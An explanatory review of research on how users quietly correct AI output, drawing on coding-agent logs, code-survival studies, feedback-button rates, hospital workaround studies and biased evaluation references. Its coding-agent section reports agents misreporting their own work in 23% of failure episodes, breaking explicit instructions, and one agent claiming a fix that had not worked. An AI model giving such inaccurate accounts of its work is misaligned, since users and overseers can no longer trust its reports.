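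Models have improved further since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

Neither result includes a new figure for clean-up time, which has also become harder to measure. Some programmers in the second experiment told METR that they often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

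## What coding-agent logs and repository histories show

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits several of them, runs commands and then tells the user that it has finished. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to build the list of upcoming inspections, and it leaves out today's, the same mistake the assistant made. She can type "today's inspections are missing" and have the agent fix it, or she can open the file and change `>` to `>=` herself.

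A session log records the developer's messages and the agent's actions, so it includes any complaint she makes to the agent. If she edits the file herself instead, the log may end with the agent's statement that its code works. To find her repair, someone would have to compare the code the agent wrote with the code she committed.

Agents could make silent correction less common, because a programmer who didn't write the code may find it easier to describe a fault than to track down the faulty line. But agents also produce much more code at a time, so she may read less of it.

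### From the session log to the commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using logs from programmers who had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. The current version of the dataset runs to September 2026 and covers almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories.

The researchers' software replays every edit the agent made, in order, and labels each line as the agent's or as older code. It then checks which of the agent's lines are in the commit. The agent may have rewritten a missing line itself, or the user may have deleted or overwritten it.

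| What happened to the agent's lines | First release (April 2026) | Current version (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Agent rewrote them | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| User deleted them | 42.2% | 29.8% |
| User overwrote them | 4.2% | 2.7% |

The last row is 100% minus the other three rows. It suggests that these programmers rarely rewrote an agent's code by hand. Agents rewrote three times as many of their own lines, typically because the user had pushed back, and the log records those corrections. This is the best evidence that silent rewriting is a small part of what happens to agent code, at least among these users.

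However, the table counts lines, and an error may take up only one. Suppose each commit contained 100 lines of agent code and the user corrected two or three of them. Overwriting would account for less than 3% of the lines, even though every commit needed a repair.

The deletions are harder to interpret, because a user may delete code that is wrong, that she no longer wants, or that she never asked for. She may also delete a line and write her own version elsewhere, which the software would not count as a rewrite. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 of them, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In the other eight, it reappeared with a few changes or resembled something in the commit. If 8% of all deletions were rewrites, the share of lines that users rewrote would rise from 2.7% to about 5%. That share is still small, but the check didn't establish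 how many of the other deletions removed errors.

The breakdown also leaves out the 23% of sessions in the first release in which people wrote all the committed code. In most of these, the agent probably explained code or ran commands, but the group would also include sessions in which users threw away everything the agent wrote and wrote their own. If a user gave up without committing anything, the tool would not have published the log, so the dataset probably overstates agents' success.

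The rise from 44% to 59% may reflect changes in the sample rather than better agents. The number of repositories more than tripled between the two versions, and the share of sessions with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, fell from 85% to 69%. About 16% of all sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Everyone in the dataset chose to publish their sessions, and companies' private code may need more or less correction.

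In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, compared with 44% in the first release. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort the pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing. A correction could also supply information that the user had left out, so the 50.2% figure doesn't mean that half of the agent's work was wrong.

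The rate varied by type of work and reached 74% for user interfaces, perhaps partly because people can see a misplaced button without reading any code. A wrong comparison in a list of inspections is easier to miss.

### Complaints without the code

Most session logs aren't linked to a commit, so a researcher who has only the conversation can't see the programmer's direct edits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for cases where an agent departed from what the programmer had asked for or meant. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, then on a second pass rejected almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

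The researchers counted an episode only if the programmer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. They excluded problems that programmers handled by silently rejecting the output or editing the code themselves, so their total is a lower bound on the problems programmers encountered. The study also isn't independent of SWE-chat, because 5,785 of its sessions come from that dataset's first release.

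Even when the programmer complained, the log usually didn't show how the problem ended. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those needed an explicit correction from the user. In the roughly 14,600 episodes with no visible resolution, the agent may have fixed the fault without anyone confirming it, or the programmer may have given up or repaired the code by hand. In that last case, the developer would know that something had gone wrong but would never see the corrected code.

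Pushback is also a poor measure of bugs, since agents wrote faulty code in only 18% of episodes. They broke an explicit instruction in 38%, misread what the programmer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%. An episode could have more than one of these problems. Users were partly responsible for some of the misreadings, 44% of which followed a request that left out something important. For example, one agent took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling, when the programmer wanted separate pages.

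The rate of these episodes declined from September 2024 to April 2026. Agents probably got better at following instructions, but the rate would also have fallen if programmers had checked less or made more repairs by hand.

### Following a line after the merge

Session logs also miss errors that someone finds after the commit. If a colleague notices the missing inspections two weeks later and changes the line, the repository records the date of the change, the account that made it and a short message about it. Researchers can use these histories to follow an agent's code for months after a project merges the pull request into its main code.

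Tracking a line of code is difficult because its line number and file name can change. If someone adds ten lines near the top of a file, line 40 becomes line 50, and software that checks only line 40 will report a change that never happened. Renaming the file can make every line in it seem to disappear. A more careful method tracks each line as it moves within the file or into another one.

The measured share of code that later changes depends heavily on how lines are tracked. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 repositories. In a sample of those lines, tracking by line number suggested that 64.5% of the human-written ones had later changed, while following the lines themselves gave 29.0%. One of the researchers then read the history of 299 lines by hand, and the team estimated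 from this check that about 36% of the changes reported by line number were real, compared with 99% of those found by following the lines themselves.

Code merged in July has also had less time to change than code merged in January. Researchers correct for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It gives a hazard ratio, which compares how likely unchanged lines in two groups are to change at any given moment. If one in 1,000 unchanged human lines changes on a particular day, and 0.8 in 1,000 unchanged agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the agent's code tends to last longer.

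Projects often store copies of other people's code, or files that software generates, and replace them wholesale, so these files need to be left out when measuring how much code changes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 96% of the lines in such files came from human pull requests, most of them from a single file. Including them raised the share of human lines that were changed to 46.5%, from 25.0%, and would have made agent code look far more durable by comparison.

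### Devin's code and one very large pull request

Programmers hand over whole tasks to the agent Devin. By the end of 2025, after at least five months, 21.5% of the lines Devin wrote had changed, compared with 20.1% for agents that people supervise more closely, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and 25.0% for humans. The differences were not statistically significant.

Whether Devin's code seems to last longer than human code depends on how the data are weighted. When every line counts equally, the hazard ratio is 0.90, so Devin's code seems to last slightly longer. The ratio is 1.19 when every pull request counts equally and 1.56 when every block of neighbouring lines does. Most of the difference comes from one pull request in which Devin added 36,537 lines, 42% of all its lines in the dataset. Fewer than 5% of the lines in that pull request changed. Without it, the line-by-line ratio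 rises to 1.42, although neither 0.90 nor 1.42 is significantly different from 1.

Comparisons of how soon code changes can depend on whether the analysis treats each line as independent. Lines in the same repository often change together, as when one commit reformats a hundred of them, so they aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses with different combinations of reasonable choices, 22 of which compared Devin's code with human code from all the repositories. They found that Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of the 22 when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, which is no more than they would expect by chance.

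Another 22 analyses compared Devin's code only with human code from the same repositories, and none found a significant difference. But only 31 repositories contained both, so these analyses would probably miss any difference smaller than about threefold.

The results for the supervised agents were more consistent. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and changed sooner in only one. Copilot accounted for much of this result. A company could still choose a method that made its agent look good, and each choice involved could be defensible.

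### Who repairs agent code?

When someone asks an agent to fix its earlier work, the request passes through the developer's systems and may stay in a log. If a person fixes the code by hand, the repair may appear only in the project's repository. Three studies reach different conclusions about whether people or agents make more of these repairs.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that people made 83% of the later commits to 508 agent-created files in 100 repositories. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 70% of the pull requests that repaired an agent's earlier one were opened by the same agent. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories and found that people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to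 agent code.

| Study | What it counts | By people | By agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to files that agents created | 83% | 17% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines of agent code changed in bug fixes | More than half | Nearly half |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that fixed an agent's pull request within 30 days | 27% | 73% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies counting different things. Only 12% of the commits in Sawada and colleagues' data were bug fixes, while 22% added features. Their 83% figure mostly reflects people building on an agent's files, so it can't be the share of errors that people repaired.

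Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a repair only if it was a separate pull request, labelled as a fix, that edited one of the same files within 30 days. If a programmer corrected the agent's code while adding a new feature, the correction would not count. Of the agent pull requests they followed, 22.9% had a later fix that touched the same file, but they found that only 4.5% had one that repaired the agent's change. Counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the number of repairs about fivefold.

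The studies also cover different agents, but this doesn't explain the gap. Sawada and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex because its commits appear under the programmer's own name. If Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had also left out fixes to Codex's work, the human share of repairs in their data would have fallen from 27% to about 17%, widening the gap.

Names in a repository don't reliably show who did the work. A programmer can ask an agent for a fix and commit it herself, so some of the "human" repairs are probably the work of agents. In other cases, an agent opens a pull request to fix its own code after a person has noticed the fault and told it what to do. The agent then gets credit for a repair that wouldn't have happened without that person. None of the three studies measured who found the errors.

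Rahman and colleagues counted changes to agent code in their own data in several ways, including over periods as short as a week, and found each time that people made most of them. When an agent did make a change, it was almost always to code it had written itself. This supports the view that people do most of the maintenance, but the counts include all changes, so agents could still be making most of the repairs. The dispute also rests on less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests, because three of the four studies took their pull requests from the same collection. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) assembled that collection in *AIDev* from 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Most of the code dates from the first half of 2025, and people may now leave more of the repairs to agents.

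### Changed code and wrong code

The highest figure for later changes comes from *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026), which studied student teams that spent four months building a web application with a chat assistant based on GPT-4. The students committed code from 83 of 150 sampled conversations that had produced code. They later changed 74% of the committed code, after an average of about 15 days.

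The researchers counted changed lines without separating repairs from other edits, so the 74% figure isn't an error rate. The students were building their first substantial application, and some of the code they committed in the first month would have needed to change as the project grew, no matter who wrote it. They did run into real problems, and one described a teammate's generated code as practically unmaintainable. The project also took place in the winter of 2023–24 with an assistant that was not an agent, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools.

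A commit labeled as a fix may not repair an error. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one commit changed 128 lines that Devin had written to make them follow a project's style rules. In 111 of those lines, it changed only things like names and spacing, not the code's structure. Its message began with "fix:", so a simple keyword search counted it as a bug fix, but two of three language models classified it as an improvement to working code.

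Errors like this can change a study's conclusion. Xia and Miller found that people and agents changed agent code at about the same overall rate as human code, but that bug fixes and similar repairs were 49% more frequent in agent code. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. They classified most commits by rules and keywords, and used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of result depends on the classifier. Once they corrected for the language models' mistakes, about a quarter of the commits that changed agent code repaired a defect, almost the same share as for human code.

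If only a quarter of these commits are repairs, the share of code that changes is a poor estimate of the error rate. The 4.0% figure is closer, but it counts only errors that got past the first user and that someone later found, which are just part of the delivered error rate.

Code can also survive because nobody has noticed its flaws. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 22.7% of the problems automatic checks had found in agents' code were still in the latest version of the project. Sawada and colleagues add that programmers may avoid changing code they don't understand, and that some of an agent's files may never run.

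SWE-chat provides another reason not to treat survival as a sign of quality, because users kept more of the agent's code in the kind of session where a security scanner flagged more new vulnerabilities per line. In the first release, 59% of an agent's lines reached the commit when it wrote virtually all of the committed code, compared with 38% when it shared the work with a person. The researchers warn that users may have checked less when the agent wrote nearly everything. In the current version, the scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits that agents had written almost entirely, and 0.15 in commits where the work was shared.

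Careful review can keep an agent's errors out of the record of later repairs. Xia and Miller found that for every ten-point rise in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, agent code changed about 6% faster relative to human code. Projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways, but one plausible explanation is that reviewers catch some errors before the merge. If so, a developer who judged an agent by later repairs would think it made fewer mistakes in projects with better reviewers.

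## Why users fix errors without reporting them

When a chatbot gives a poor reply, most users don't object. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible failures, in which the user corrected the model, complained or restated the request, and 9% were a mixture of the two.

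The researchers conclude that a company relying on complaints and similar signals would catch just 12% of failures. It would have some warning in about 21%, though, because users also objected to something in the mixed conversations.

### How two AI models judged 100,000 chats

AI models did the labelling. Potts and Sudhof each read a sample of conversations to identify the kinds of failure to look for, then supervised two models that refined the instructions. Three models first tagged every conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation, to decide whether the conversation had failed.

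On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these decisions. When they read the conversations instead of the tags, they agreed on 86%. The higher figure shows that the method is consistent, but two models that read the same mistaken tag will probably make the same mistake. The models agreed less about the tags themselves, scoring 0.49 for factual errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

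Some of the signals are also not errors in the usual sense. They include giving the user more than they asked for and answering an unclear request without asking what it meant. A user could be happy with such a reply.

### What "invisible" covers

Suppose the clerk asks ChatGPT for her letter, gets one that says 14 March, and corrects the date in her word processor. The conversation ends after a single reply. The log would look the same if she had missed the error, or had disliked the draft and written her own. The instructions to the models define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or react to, but the log can't show whether she caught the error. The 79% therefore combines errors people missed, errors they fixed elsewhere, and replies they abandoned.

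The most common pattern was the walkaway, in which the user stops without getting what they wanted and without saying so. The confidence trap, in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the model gave with complete confidence, was also common. Only the confidence trap is clearly a missed error, and even there the evidence that the user accepted the answer may be that they didn't reply.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain. Almost any failure in these conversations would count as invisible. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%. That is still high, and developers have good reason to care about users who leave after one bad reply, but users also leave when they are satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction (2025)* found positive feedback in only 1.25%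 of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation.

The models in WildChat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are long out of date. Potts and Sudhof therefore had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 single-message WildChat conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, although Opus graded some of its own answers. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers, so none could object.

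Both researchers work for the company Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. They recommend their categories as a tool for monitoring AI products, so the company may benefit if developers believe that complaints miss most failures. They have published their code and data, so others can check the labels.

### How often people press the button

A feedback button lets users object without writing another message, but they rarely press it. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Tencent researchers, reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks, and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns. Feedback rates were slightly higher for two research tools: Asta, which finds papers and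 writes reports on them (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026), and a public website where AI reviews research papers (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026).

| Product | What the rate counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI assistant | Sessions with a dislike | 0.16% |
| Google's coding assistant | Turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% |
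| Asta | Reports with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Under 2% |
| AI paper reviewer | Comments with a vote | 1.5% up, 1.0% down |

These figures are not the report rate, r, because they are shares of all outputs, including the good ones, and three of the four count praise. In the housing-office example, staff reported 0.7% of letters, but a much better model could produce the same share if users reported more of their fixes. If only 2% of letters had errors and staff fixed 70% of those, reporting half of the fixes would also give 0.7%.

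The programmers and the assistant's developers all worked at Google, and the company's researchers could read the logs. The contracts and privacy rules that often separate users from developers therefore can't explain the low rate.

The programmers did express frustration in their messages. A language model classified about 7% of all turns, or roughly 2,500, as negative in tone, including one that read "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" By comparison, there were 200 ratings of either kind. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. An annoyed message doesn't prove that the reply was wrong, since people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand.

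Hong and colleagues found a similar gap. Alongside the 65 dislikes, they counted 199 complaints in words, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. They used software to find messages that closely resembled the previous request, and a language model to check the matches. Some of these users may only have wanted a second version, because people use the assistant for chat and role-play as well as questions. Even so, counting only dislikes would have missed nearly all the signs of trouble.

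### Who presses it

Microsoft advises product designers to use other data alongside user feedback because of reporting bias, in which people with moderate views don't give feedback. A clerk who corrects a mistake in a few seconds probably has a moderate view of it.

The bias also depends on what people were doing. In the deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, where ratings made the system look far worse than it was, users were more than 28 times as likely to rate some types of interaction as others. But ratings don't always skew negative. Users of the AI paper reviewer gave 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes, so a developer can't correct for the bias just by assuming that unhappy users rate more often.

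For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Frequent users were more likely to have pressed the thumbs buttons, and people who had used other AI or data-science tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak.

The survey can't show how common feedback is, because the researchers sought people who had given some, and 84% of respondents had. More than half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Ratings in product logs are far rarer. The respondents may have been unusually keen to give feedback, or may have overestimated how often they clicked. Either way, developers have reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how often they report problems.

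### What the user knows and an AI judge doesn't

A developer who receives few reports could use another AI model to look for bad replies. This would make up for users' silence only if the model could detect the errors they notice.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply. They asked AI models to improve each reply, once with the objection and once without it. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% with it and 26% without.

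The researchers then selected the cases in which only the version written with the objection resolved the problem, and asked a stronger model which version was better. It chose the corrected version in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it rated the two equal or chose the version that still had the problem.

One weakness of these figures is that an AI model also judged whether each problem had been resolved, and its judgments on the real conversations matched a person's only a little better than chance. The match was much closer in a second experiment, where the researchers planted errors in good replies and wrote the objections with a model's help. One kind of planted error could remove the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Objections raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, and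 the small model's from 43% to 78%.

Liu and colleagues argued that feedback in chat logs is a noisy signal for training. The newer results don't entirely contradict this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter the objections, and it classified more than half as not applying to other users with the same question. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. The remaining objections could still be very useful.

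Hong and colleagues also tested how well 26 models could tell which replies users had liked. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, but it recognised only 61.5% of the replies that had drawn a negative reaction. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6%. Many of the bad replies were wordy or insensitive rather than factually wrong, and the researchers suspect that such faults are harder for models to recognise. A wrong date can be even harder to recognise if the model judging the reply can't check it against the engineer's schedule.

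### Nurses who fetched their own linen

Chat logs don't show why people fix errors without reporting them, and some of the most detailed evidence on that question comes from hospitals. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing.

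The researchers recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as entering a patient's diet incorrectly in the computer. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of a nurse's work, such as missing medicines or broken equipment. For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. They didn't look for the cause or tell anyone who could remove it. The researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem, however small, as doing more.

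A nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit's supply, including extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes. But the people responsible for linen had no new reason to send more, and the other unit now had less.

Nurses did occasionally report errors. In one case, an intensive-care nurse transferred a sleeping two-year-old to another ward and left the child on a specialised bed that intensive care needed back. A nurse on the receiving ward returned the bed and also rang the intensive-care manager to explain the mistake. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

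Of the nurses whom the researchers watched for a whole shift, nine in ten stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average, so laziness or indifference does not explain their behavior. Tucker and Edmondson instead blame features of hospital work that usually seem like strengths. Hospitals value nurses who take personal responsibility for solving problems. They also staff their units tightly, so nurses have little time to trace a cause, and give nurses more independence, which leaves fewer managers nearby to hear about problems. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems, and quoted Tucker as saying there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

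The comparison with AI has limits. A wrong date is easier to overlook than a missing sheet. A third of the observation took place in one intensive-care unit, and the 93% refers to problems like missing supplies, not to the errors. Reporting was in some ways harder for the nurses, who had to find a busy manager, than for the clerk, who may only have to click a button. On the other hand, a housing office can't retrain a language model the way a hospital can reorganise its own linen supply.

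### Fixing is quicker than reporting

The clerk can correct "14 March" by deleting one character, but to report the error usefully, she has to find the feedback button, explain what was wrong and perhaps check that the conversation contains nothing confidential.

Suppose reporting an error takes a clerk a minute, and one report in a thousand leads to an improvement that saves 10,000 users ten seconds a week each. On average, a report then saves users a combined 100 seconds a week, so it is well worth making. But the clerk herself saves only a hundredth of a second a week on average, so she would need more than a century to recover the minute it took.

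Both company studies attribute the low rates to users having little reason to give feedback. Nam and colleagues say that users at Google rarely left ratings because they weren't motivated to interrupt their work, and Hong and colleagues say that pressing a button does almost nothing to help users finish their task. However, both groups inferred this from logs and did not ask the users. A company may also be more comfortable concluding that its customers are busy than that they have given up on the company.

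Cooper and Zafiroglu asked people in their survey why they had given no feedback, but only 78 explained. Of these, 21 lacked the time or interest, which fits the companies' explanation. Another 27 hadn't known they could give feedback, seven didn't know how, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Most respondents who had given feedback found it easy, so effort may put people off less than not noticing the button. ChatGPT was only six months old at the time, and more people may know about the buttons now.

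People are much more willing to object when doing so gets their own work done. In the coding sessions from SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back on about half of their prompts. Their messages told the agent what to change, so complaining was also a way to get the error fixed. Potts and Sudhof also found that visible failures were especially common in conversations about software. Their explanation is that programmers can often spot a mistake and are inclined to talk back.

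### When reports seem to change nothing

A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". Another asked where her ideas would go. Both had learned that speaking up was a waste of time.

AI users get little sign that anyone has read their reports. Of the 152 ChatGPT users who had written comments, 89% had received no follow-up. Only 29% agreed that the company had dealt with what prompted their comment. Almost half neither agreed nor disagreed, perhaps because they had no way to tell. Microsoft says a common fault of feedback tools is that users are unsure how the company will use their feedback.

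Yet this doesn't seem to have discouraged many of them. Only one of the 78 people who had never given feedback said it was because feedback wouldn't lead to improvements, and 79% of all respondents said they were likely to give feedback in future. That figure may overstate how many will, since people don't always act on their intentions and most of the sample had chosen to give feedback before. But the survey gives little support to the idea that people stay silent mainly because they expect to be ignored.

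Disappointment may matter more for people who meet the same error every day. A translator who corrects the same wrong term in every document will keep seeing it unless somebody retrains the translation engine or changes its settings. She might write to the agency the first few times, but if the term keeps coming back, correcting it becomes a habit.

Users who complain to the chatbot itself may not get a useful response either. Hong and colleagues found that, in a sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor response to the complaint. Some of those users presumably then did the work themselves, and that work would not appear in the log.

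### Correction as part of the job

The nurse who fetched the linen said that "working around problems is just part of my job". Seven of the nine nurses who discussed the subject said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. About 70% of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own, and one said that hers would reply, "Solve it yourself."

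Workarounds can also break the rules. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inevitable tension" for nurses who work around electronic medication systems to be a "good nurse".

Many employers explicitly require workers to correct AI output. Translation agencies pay post-editors to do it, and British councils hold social workers responsible for the notes they approve. Errors in a draft are a normal part of the job for these workers, and a post-editor who reported every one would have to report most of the work she does.

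This reason is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from nurses. The California researchers who interviewed clinicians about AI scribes asked why they edited their notes, not why they didn't report the errors. The clinicians' answers still suggest how an error can come to seem unimportant, because a false statement may have been just one of several things to change before signing.

### Use that people would rather not mention

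A clerk who tells her manager that an AI assistant got a date wrong in a letter has to admit that the assistant wrote it. She may worry that colleagues will think less of her work, or she may not have permission to use the assistant, as is the case for some social workers.

Tucker and Edmondson found a similar concern with reputation. In the hospitals they studied, nurses who raised a problem or asked for help were likely to look incompetent. For 42% of problems, nurses went to people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the cause. The researchers think this helped nurses protect their reputations and avoid unpleasant encounters with doctors and managers.

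Embarrassment should matter less when the report goes to the developer, because a thumbs-down in a personal account doesn't normally reach the user's employer. The rating still carries some risk if the developer stores the whole conversation with it, as Anthropic does. A clerk who had pasted a tenant's details into an unapproved chatbot might not want anyone to look more closely at the conversation.

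Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey didn't list embarrassment or breaking an employer's rules as reasons for not giving feedback, so it didn't measure how often either one stops people from giving it. People also stay silent when they have little to hide. The website that reviews research papers is public and its users are anonymous, yet they voted on only about one comment in forty.

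## Corrected output reused as training and test data

After the clerk changes 14 March to 4 March, the housing office files the letter with its others, and nothing shows that a machine drafted it and she corrected it. The office might later give those letters to a vendor as examples of good human writing. The vendor could train a model on them or use them as reference answers, which a test compares with a system's output. Either way, the data would include most of the machine's wording but not its wrong date.

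### One letter and two systems

Suppose system A drafted the sentence "The engineer will visit on 14 March to inspect the boiler." The clerk corrected the date, and her version became the reference. The vendor now tests A against system B, which writes "An engineer will check your boiler on 14 March." Both sentences are clear and both give the wrong date, so neither system is better. But A's sentence is one edit away from the reference, while B's is seven edits away. Dividing these counts by the reference's eleven words gives A a score of 0.09 and B 0.64, where lower is better. Even if B had given the right date, its sentence would still need six edits, and A would score much better with the wrong date.

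HTER avoids this problem because it compares each system's output with a corrected version of that same output. The bias appears when someone corrects one system's output and then uses the result to score another.

Errors the clerk missed do more direct harm. In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 finished letters still contained an error. If those letters became references, A would gain marks for repeating its mistakes and B would lose marks for avoiding them.

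### A Czech test set with a hidden history

For the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, the organisers ordered Czech translations of 130 English news stories from an agency and told it not to start from machine output. In *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) found that the agency had edited the output of ONLINE-B, one of the competing systems, and the agency later admitted it.

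The researchers paid two professional translators for new translations of the same stories. They then used BLEU to score ONLINE-B and the competition's best system, CUNI-DocTransformer. BLEU gives a translation a higher score the more short runs of words it shares with the reference.

| Reference | ONLINE-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's edited version of ONLINE-B's output | 41.1 | 35.9 |
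| First new translation | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Second new translation | 26.4 | 30.2 |

ONLINE-B led CUNI-DocTransformer by 5.2 points on the agency's reference but trailed it by 5.4 and 3.8 points on the new ones, so the choice of reference moved the gap by 9 to 11 points. Popel had built CUNI-DocTransformer and so had an interest in the result, but it also led in the competition's official human ratings, by 82.8 to 70.5. The bias did not affect these ratings because the raters compared each translation with the English original, not with the reference.

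The agency's version also kept some of the machine's errors. ONLINE-B had misspelled the company name Endeavor as "Endeavour", and the editor didn't correct it, so a system that copied the name correctly would have matched the reference less closely. In a blind comparison, editing improved the text's fluency by 2.7 points out of ten and its accuracy by 2.2. The researchers suggest the editor was more sensitive to awkward Czech than to wrong meanings.

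The organisers had told agencies that they could detect post-editing, but missed this case. Kloudová and colleagues detected it by checking whether each story's reference was closer to ONLINE-B's output or to that of CUNI-DocTransformer, which they believe was not available online when the agency did the work. The reference was closer to ONLINE-B's output in 104 of the 130 stories. This check requires a suspected system and a copy of its output, and a housing office with a folder of old letters may have neither.

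Translation researchers already knew about the bias. Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016), in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, had professionals correct the output of four older systems, then scored every system against each set of corrections. Each system got its highest score against its own corrected output. The system that human judges ranked last came first when scored against its own corrections, with a BLEU score of 35.4 against 27.8 for the runner-up.

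They recommend using several references together or, if only one is available, the corrected output of a good system that isn't in the test. Translations remove the bias entirely if the translators really do write them from scratch. Corrected output is still useful for developing a single system, since in a preliminary experiment one system usually improved most when its developers tuned it on corrections of its own output.

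### Old corrections and newer models

Companies that replace a translation system with a language model often still have years of corrections to the old system's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation at Amazon, where the new model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 24,220 corrected Hindi segments, the final text was closer to the old system's draft in 55% and closer to the new model's translation in 24%. The rest were ties.

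These corrections were poor references for the new model. Training it to imitate them raised its BLEU score by 8.4 points, but the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks, as judged by another AI model, rose by only 1.8 points. A different training method raised that share by 14.9 points while BLEU fell by one point. The two measures diverged partly because Amazon's style guide now calls for everyday loanwords, such as the English "enter" in Hindi script, where the old corrections used a formal Hindi word. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points, so the AI judge was probably a more accurate measure of quality than BLEU.

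The bias also affects tests that use labels instead of sentences. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label themes in conversations, most of them about Covid vaccination. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or change them. For the vaccination conversations, the researchers treated the majority view of five people as the right answer and scored the models against it, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79.

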